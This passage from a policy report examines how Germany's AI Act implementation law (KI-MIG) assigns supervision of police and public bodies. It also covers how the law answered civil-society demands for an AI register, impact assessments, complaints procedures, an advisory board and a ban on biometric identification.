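If the chamber found a breach by the police, it would first have to notify the interior ministry, which supervises them, and give it a reasonable time to comment. A market surveillance authority can skip this wait with most public bodies if there is imminent danger, but § 9 of the KI-MIG rules this out for law enforcement authorities. The chamber therefore could not immediately order the police to stop using a system that was misidentifying people, although it could give the ministry a short deadline and presumably act against the manufacturer in the meantime. It also could not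 fine the police.

Under AlgorithmWatch's proposal, the federal data protection commissioner would check the system instead. The commissioner already supervises how the federal police handle personal data, including images of faces, so the police would have one supervisor for both sets of rules. This weakens the government's argument that using the data protection authorities would blur responsibilities. But the commissioner's office would have to learn how to assess a product's technical documentation and testing. It would also face the same waiting period and the same ban on fines, unless the Bundestag changed those rules too.

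The law treats a state police force differently, even if it uses exactly the same software.

| User of the system | Supervisor under the final law | Supervisor if the data protection authorities had the role |
|---|---|---|
| Federal police, federal asylum office, federal courts | UKIM | Federal data protection commissioner |
| State police, local immigration offices, state courts | Authority that each Land designates | Data protection authority of the Land |

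The Länder must also comply with Article 74(8), so they cannot let an interior ministry supervise its own police. A Land can choose its data protection authority or create another body that meets the directive's conditions. Many may prefer the data protection authority because it already exists and meets those conditions.

Each Land chooses for itself, so the chamber can ensure a uniform interpretation only for federal police and courts, which are the smaller part of Germany's police and judiciary. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the government warned that differing assessments could create legal uncertainty and that delays from coordination could endanger police work. It recommended close coordination, but the KoKIVO can only advise the Länder because the constitution forbids mixing federal and state administration.

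To get around this, the Bundesrat had proposed that the law allow the Länder to sign treaties handing supervision of their own public bodies to the Federal Network Agency, including the chamber. In the same opinion, it questioned whether the chamber was legal. The government promised to consider the proposal, but the final law contains no such clause.

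## Transparency, complaints and limits on biometric surveillance

Bündnis F5 and AlgorithmWatch also asked for five safeguards that do not depend on who supervises AI: a public register, impact assessments, better ways to complain and sue, an advisory board and limits on biometric surveillance. Consumer groups shared some of these demands. *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2025), the national consumer federation vzbv's submission on the ministerial draft, recommends an easy complaints system and an advisory board. None of the eight recommendations in its summary concerns a register, impact assessments or biometric surveillance.

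### A public register of the state's AI

In April 2024, Bündnis F5 asked the digital ministers for an AI transparency register covering all the Länder. The register would also show what fundamental-rights checks each public body had carried out. The alliance also wanted officials to use it to share their experience of useful applications.

In October 2025, Sombetzki called on AlgorithmWatch's behalf for a federal version of the register, run by the Federal Network Agency, in which every federal authority would have to enter its systems. She left out the Länder because the constitution does not let the federation create a joint register with them. Federal law can bind their authorities only where they carry out federal law. The implementation law could therefore not have created the alliance's cross-state register, which would need an agreement among the Länder or a constitutional amendment.

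The AI Act already provides for an EU database in which providers must register most Annex III systems and public bodies must register their use of them (Articles 49 and 71). Much of the database will be public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and the responsible supervisors can read. Unlike other public bodies, authorities in these fields do not have to enter a summary of their impact assessment.

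Sombetzki's main criticism was that the database will contain only a small share of the state's systems and very little about each. She wanted the national register to cover all automated decision systems, whether or not they are high-risk. Authorities would have to state what problem a system is meant to solve, how it affects fundamental rights, how much energy it uses and who is responsible for it. Neither of her submissions mentions the database's closed section, although it hides many of the uses that worried AlgorithmWatch most. She wanted all federal authorities to take part, which would include the federal police, but did not explain how the register should handle information they keep secret.

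A mandatory register would give authorities a second database to fill in. Sombetzki proposed an interface between the two, and argued that the register could replace voluntary platforms such as the digital ministry's AI marketplace. This mostly resolves the problem, because there is little to duplicate for systems that are not high-risk, and for high-risk systems an authority would only have to add the extra information. That would still take work, but authorities could also use the register to find software that others already use instead of developing their own. The Netherlands already has a national register.

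Her constitutional argument for a register is weaker, so the case for one is mainly political. She pointed out that parliament must itself decide essential questions that affect fundamental rights, but conceded that the right to freedom of information covers only sources that are already generally accessible. It does not oblige the state to create new ones.

The Bundesregierung's bill budgeted for an interface to the EU database but proposed no national register. The Bundestag added a register in June 2026, but it is not public. Under § 20 of the KI-MIG, the Federal Network Agency keeps a list of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as those that control power or water supplies, and may not pass the information to outsiders. Article 49 of the AI Act requires these systems to be registered at national level. There are good security reasons for keeping the details secret, but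 the list does not provide the transparency that the alliance and AlgorithmWatch wanted.

### Impact assessments

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The same duty applies to private providers of public services and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems in critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment must cover:

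- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
- how people will oversee it
- what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update its assessment if these facts change.

In April 2024, after the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, Bündnis F5 demanded more than Article 27 requires. It asked public bodies to examine AI applications systematically in every phase of their introduction and use, with broad participation by those concerned. The Act does not make participation compulsory, and Article 27 covers only high-risk systems. For instance, a chatbot that misinforms people about their entitlements may well fall outside the article, even though its mistakes could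 cost them money.

Germany did not extend the duty to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27. Under the law as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, organisations can be fined for skipping an assessment or for one that is faulty, outdated or unreported. But public bodies, which make up most of the organisations Article 27 was written for, are exempt, so a bank or an insurer can be fined but a job centre cannot. The Federal Network Agency can still order a federal authority to carry out a missing assessment. The exemption is not unusual, since German data protection law also exempts public bodies from fines, but it makes the quality of public-sector assessments depend heavily on whether supervisors read them.

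### Complaints and lawsuits by associations

Anyone with reason to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy.

The ministerial draft provided for an easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly complaints system. The government bill dropped this wording and referred only to the technical rules on accessibility for people with disabilities. In March 2026 Sombetzki asked the Bundestag to restore the wording, which it did in June. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), Die Linke voted for the coalition's amendments in three of the other committees involved, although it abstained there on the bill as a whole. Restoring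 the wording is AlgorithmWatch's clearest success among the five safeguards, though vzbv had also praised the original wording and may have contributed.

The Bundestag added that the system must enable people to submit "sufficiently precise and adequately reasoned" complaints. The agency could meet this requirement with a form that guides people through the relevant questions. It could also use the phrase to turn away vague complaints, which would be a problem for people who know only that software was involved in a decision.

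AlgorithmWatch and vzbv wanted the Federal Network Agency to remain complainants' contact throughout the procedure, as it does under Germany's digital services law. vzbv warned of "Behörden-Ping-Pong", in which someone files a complaint through a modern portal and then has to deal with another authority by letter or even fax. The final law does not prevent this, since the agency forwards the complaint if another market surveillance authority is responsible and tells the complainant where it has gone.

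The two organisations also wanted the agency to help people use their rights, including the right under Article 86 to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk AI. Sombetzki argued that people can hardly tell when such a system has affected them. § 12 of the KI-MIG requires the agency to provide guidance for companies and public bodies that have duties under the AI Act. It does not require similar help for the people affected, though the agency may choose to offer it. The law protects employees better, since it extends the whistleblower act to reports of AI Act breaches.

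In its April 2024 paper and again in its recommendations for the 2025 election, Bündnis F5 asked for associations to have the right to sue over systematic algorithmic discrimination, so that a remedy would not depend on individual complaints. The demand concerned the general equal-treatment act (AGG), which covers mainly employment and private contracts. The alliance also wanted the AGG to cover proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, an employer's software might sort applicants by when they left school, which reveals their approximate age.

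vzbv proposed a different route. The AI Act adds itself to the list of EU laws that consumer associations can enforce through representative actions, and vzbv wanted Germany to reflect this in its injunctions act (UKlaG). That would help associations act against companies that break the AI Act, but it would not change the definition of discrimination. The implementation law amends neither the AGG nor the UKlaG. For the alliance this was less of a defeat than it looks, because it had never tied its demand to this particular law.

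### An advisory board

The AI Act creates an EU advisory forum that includes civil society members, but does not require national ones. AlgorithmWatch and vzbv wanted a German advisory board at the Federal Network Agency, modelled on the one that already advises the agency on digital services. vzbv argued that companies have direct contact with the supervisors, for example in regulatory sandboxes, while researchers and civil society have no comparable channel. It also pointed out that the EU's scientific experts advise national authorities only on request, so problems that the authorities have not noticed may never come up.

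AlgorithmWatch's version of the board would have had considerable independence. It would have set its own rules of procedure, commissioned studies, usually met in public, and had a secretariat and allowances for its members. In March 2026 Sombetzki added that members should be able to see documents such as the final reports on sandbox tests, since without such access a board could do little more than comment on the information the agency chose to share.

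The government changed its draft but did not create a board. The bill tasked the KoKIVO, the agency's coordination centre, with ensuring "appropriate, transparent and regular" involvement of civil society, trade unions, business, research and the Länder. Sombetzki found this too vague, but the final law kept the wording. Civil-society organisations can cite it if the agency ignores them, but it gives them no right to documents, a budget or a fixed number of meetings.

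In a resolution of 11 June 2026, the Bundestag (2026) announced that its digital committee would discuss the AI Act's application every six months with representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research. These representatives could use the meetings to raise problems with members of parliament, who can change the law. But they would be advising parliament rather than the agency, and because the meetings are a promise by the committee about its own work, a future committee could drop them.

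### Biometric identification in public places

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually by their faces, without their active involvement. Article 5 of the AI Act bans its live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for kidnapping victims, preventing a terrorist attack or finding suspects in serious crimes. Police can use these exceptions only if national law allows it. The Act requires authorisation for searches in recorded footage but does not impose a general ban on them. Member states may adopt stricter rules for both live and recorded footage.

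AlgorithmWatch wanted Germany to use this freedom for a national ban. The demand appears in the June 2024 version of its lobby-register entry and was still in the version of 1 July 2026, *Gemeinwohlorientierte und effektive Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung* (2026). The security chapters of the alliance's papers for the digital ministers and the 2025 election call for limits on spyware and a review of surveillance powers, but not for this ban.

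According to Sombetzki, German law gives police no legal basis for remote biometric identification, either live or on recordings. If so, police in Germany cannot use the AI Act's exceptions for live identification, and a national ban would mostly confirm the current position on live use but change more for recordings. Sombetzki also complained that authorities repeatedly stretch existing powers to justify such searches, which an explicit ban would make harder.

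In October 2025 Sombetzki criticised an interior ministry draft because she considered its investigative powers directly contrary to the AI Act's bans. By March 2026 the interior and justice ministries had both presented drafts that would let law enforcement authorities automatically match biometric data with publicly available data from the internet. Investigators could, for instance, look for a suspect's face in photos on social media.

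Sombetzki said that parts of these drafts contradicted the AI Act. The most relevant ban is probably the one on building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. Police probably could not search the web for a face at any scale without such a database, so her concern seems justified, although this would depend on the technical design.

The implementation law, the KI-MIG, contains no national limits on biometric identification. Leaving the matter to other laws made new restrictions less likely, because two ministries were planning to widen police powers. One argument for the omission is that the KI-MIG deals with authorities, innovation and fines, while police powers belong in the code of criminal procedure and the police acts. A federal ban also could not easily have covered every use, because the Länder make much of Germany's police law.

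### A refused benefit

Suppose that in 2028 a federal authority refuses a woman a social benefit after an AI system has assessed her eligibility. The requirements for high-risk systems like this one should apply by then.

The authority must tell her that it uses the system. She can look it up in the EU database, where she should find its purpose and a summary of the authority's impact assessment. She can also ask the authority for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the refusal. If the software only sorted her documents, it might not count as high-risk, in which case she would have no right to this explanation under the AI Act. She could still have learned that the authority used the software from the register AlgorithmWatch wanted.

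If she gets no proper explanation or suspects an error in the system, she can complain to the Federal Network Agency. The agency also supervises this use, so she would not have to deal with another market surveillance authority. If she suspects discrimination, the agency should also forward her complaint to the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, which can request the system's documentation.

If the Federal Network Agency finds a breach, it can order the authority to correct the problem or stop using the system, normally after hearing from the responsible ministry. It could not fine the authority for refusing her an explanation, though it could fine a private company for doing so.

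To get the benefit, she would still have to file an objection with the authority, usually within one month, and go to a social court if the objection fails. A complaint about the AI system does not extend the deadline, so she may have to object before she knows what the software did. Information from the agency's investigation could help her case, but the KI-MIG gives her no right to see the file.

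Her complaint would be more complicated if a city had refused her housing benefit. The Federal Network Agency would forward it to the authority designated by her Land, and she would have to correspond with that authority from then on.

### Outcome of the demands

| Demand | Made by | Outcome in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| AI transparency register across the Länder | Bündnis F5 | Not met; outside the federation's powers |
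| Mandatory federal AI transparency register | AlgorithmWatch | Not met |
| Impact assessments for public bodies' AI in every phase | Bündnis F5 | Partly met, but only through the AI Act's narrower duty |
| Accessible complaints system with one contact throughout | AlgorithmWatch | Partly met; no single contact |
| Association lawsuits against algorithmic discrimination | Bündnis F5 | Not met; directed at the AGG |
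| Advisory board with civil-society members | AlgorithmWatch | Partly met; a duty to involve civil society, but no board |
| National ban on remote biometric identification in public places | AlgorithmWatch | Not met |
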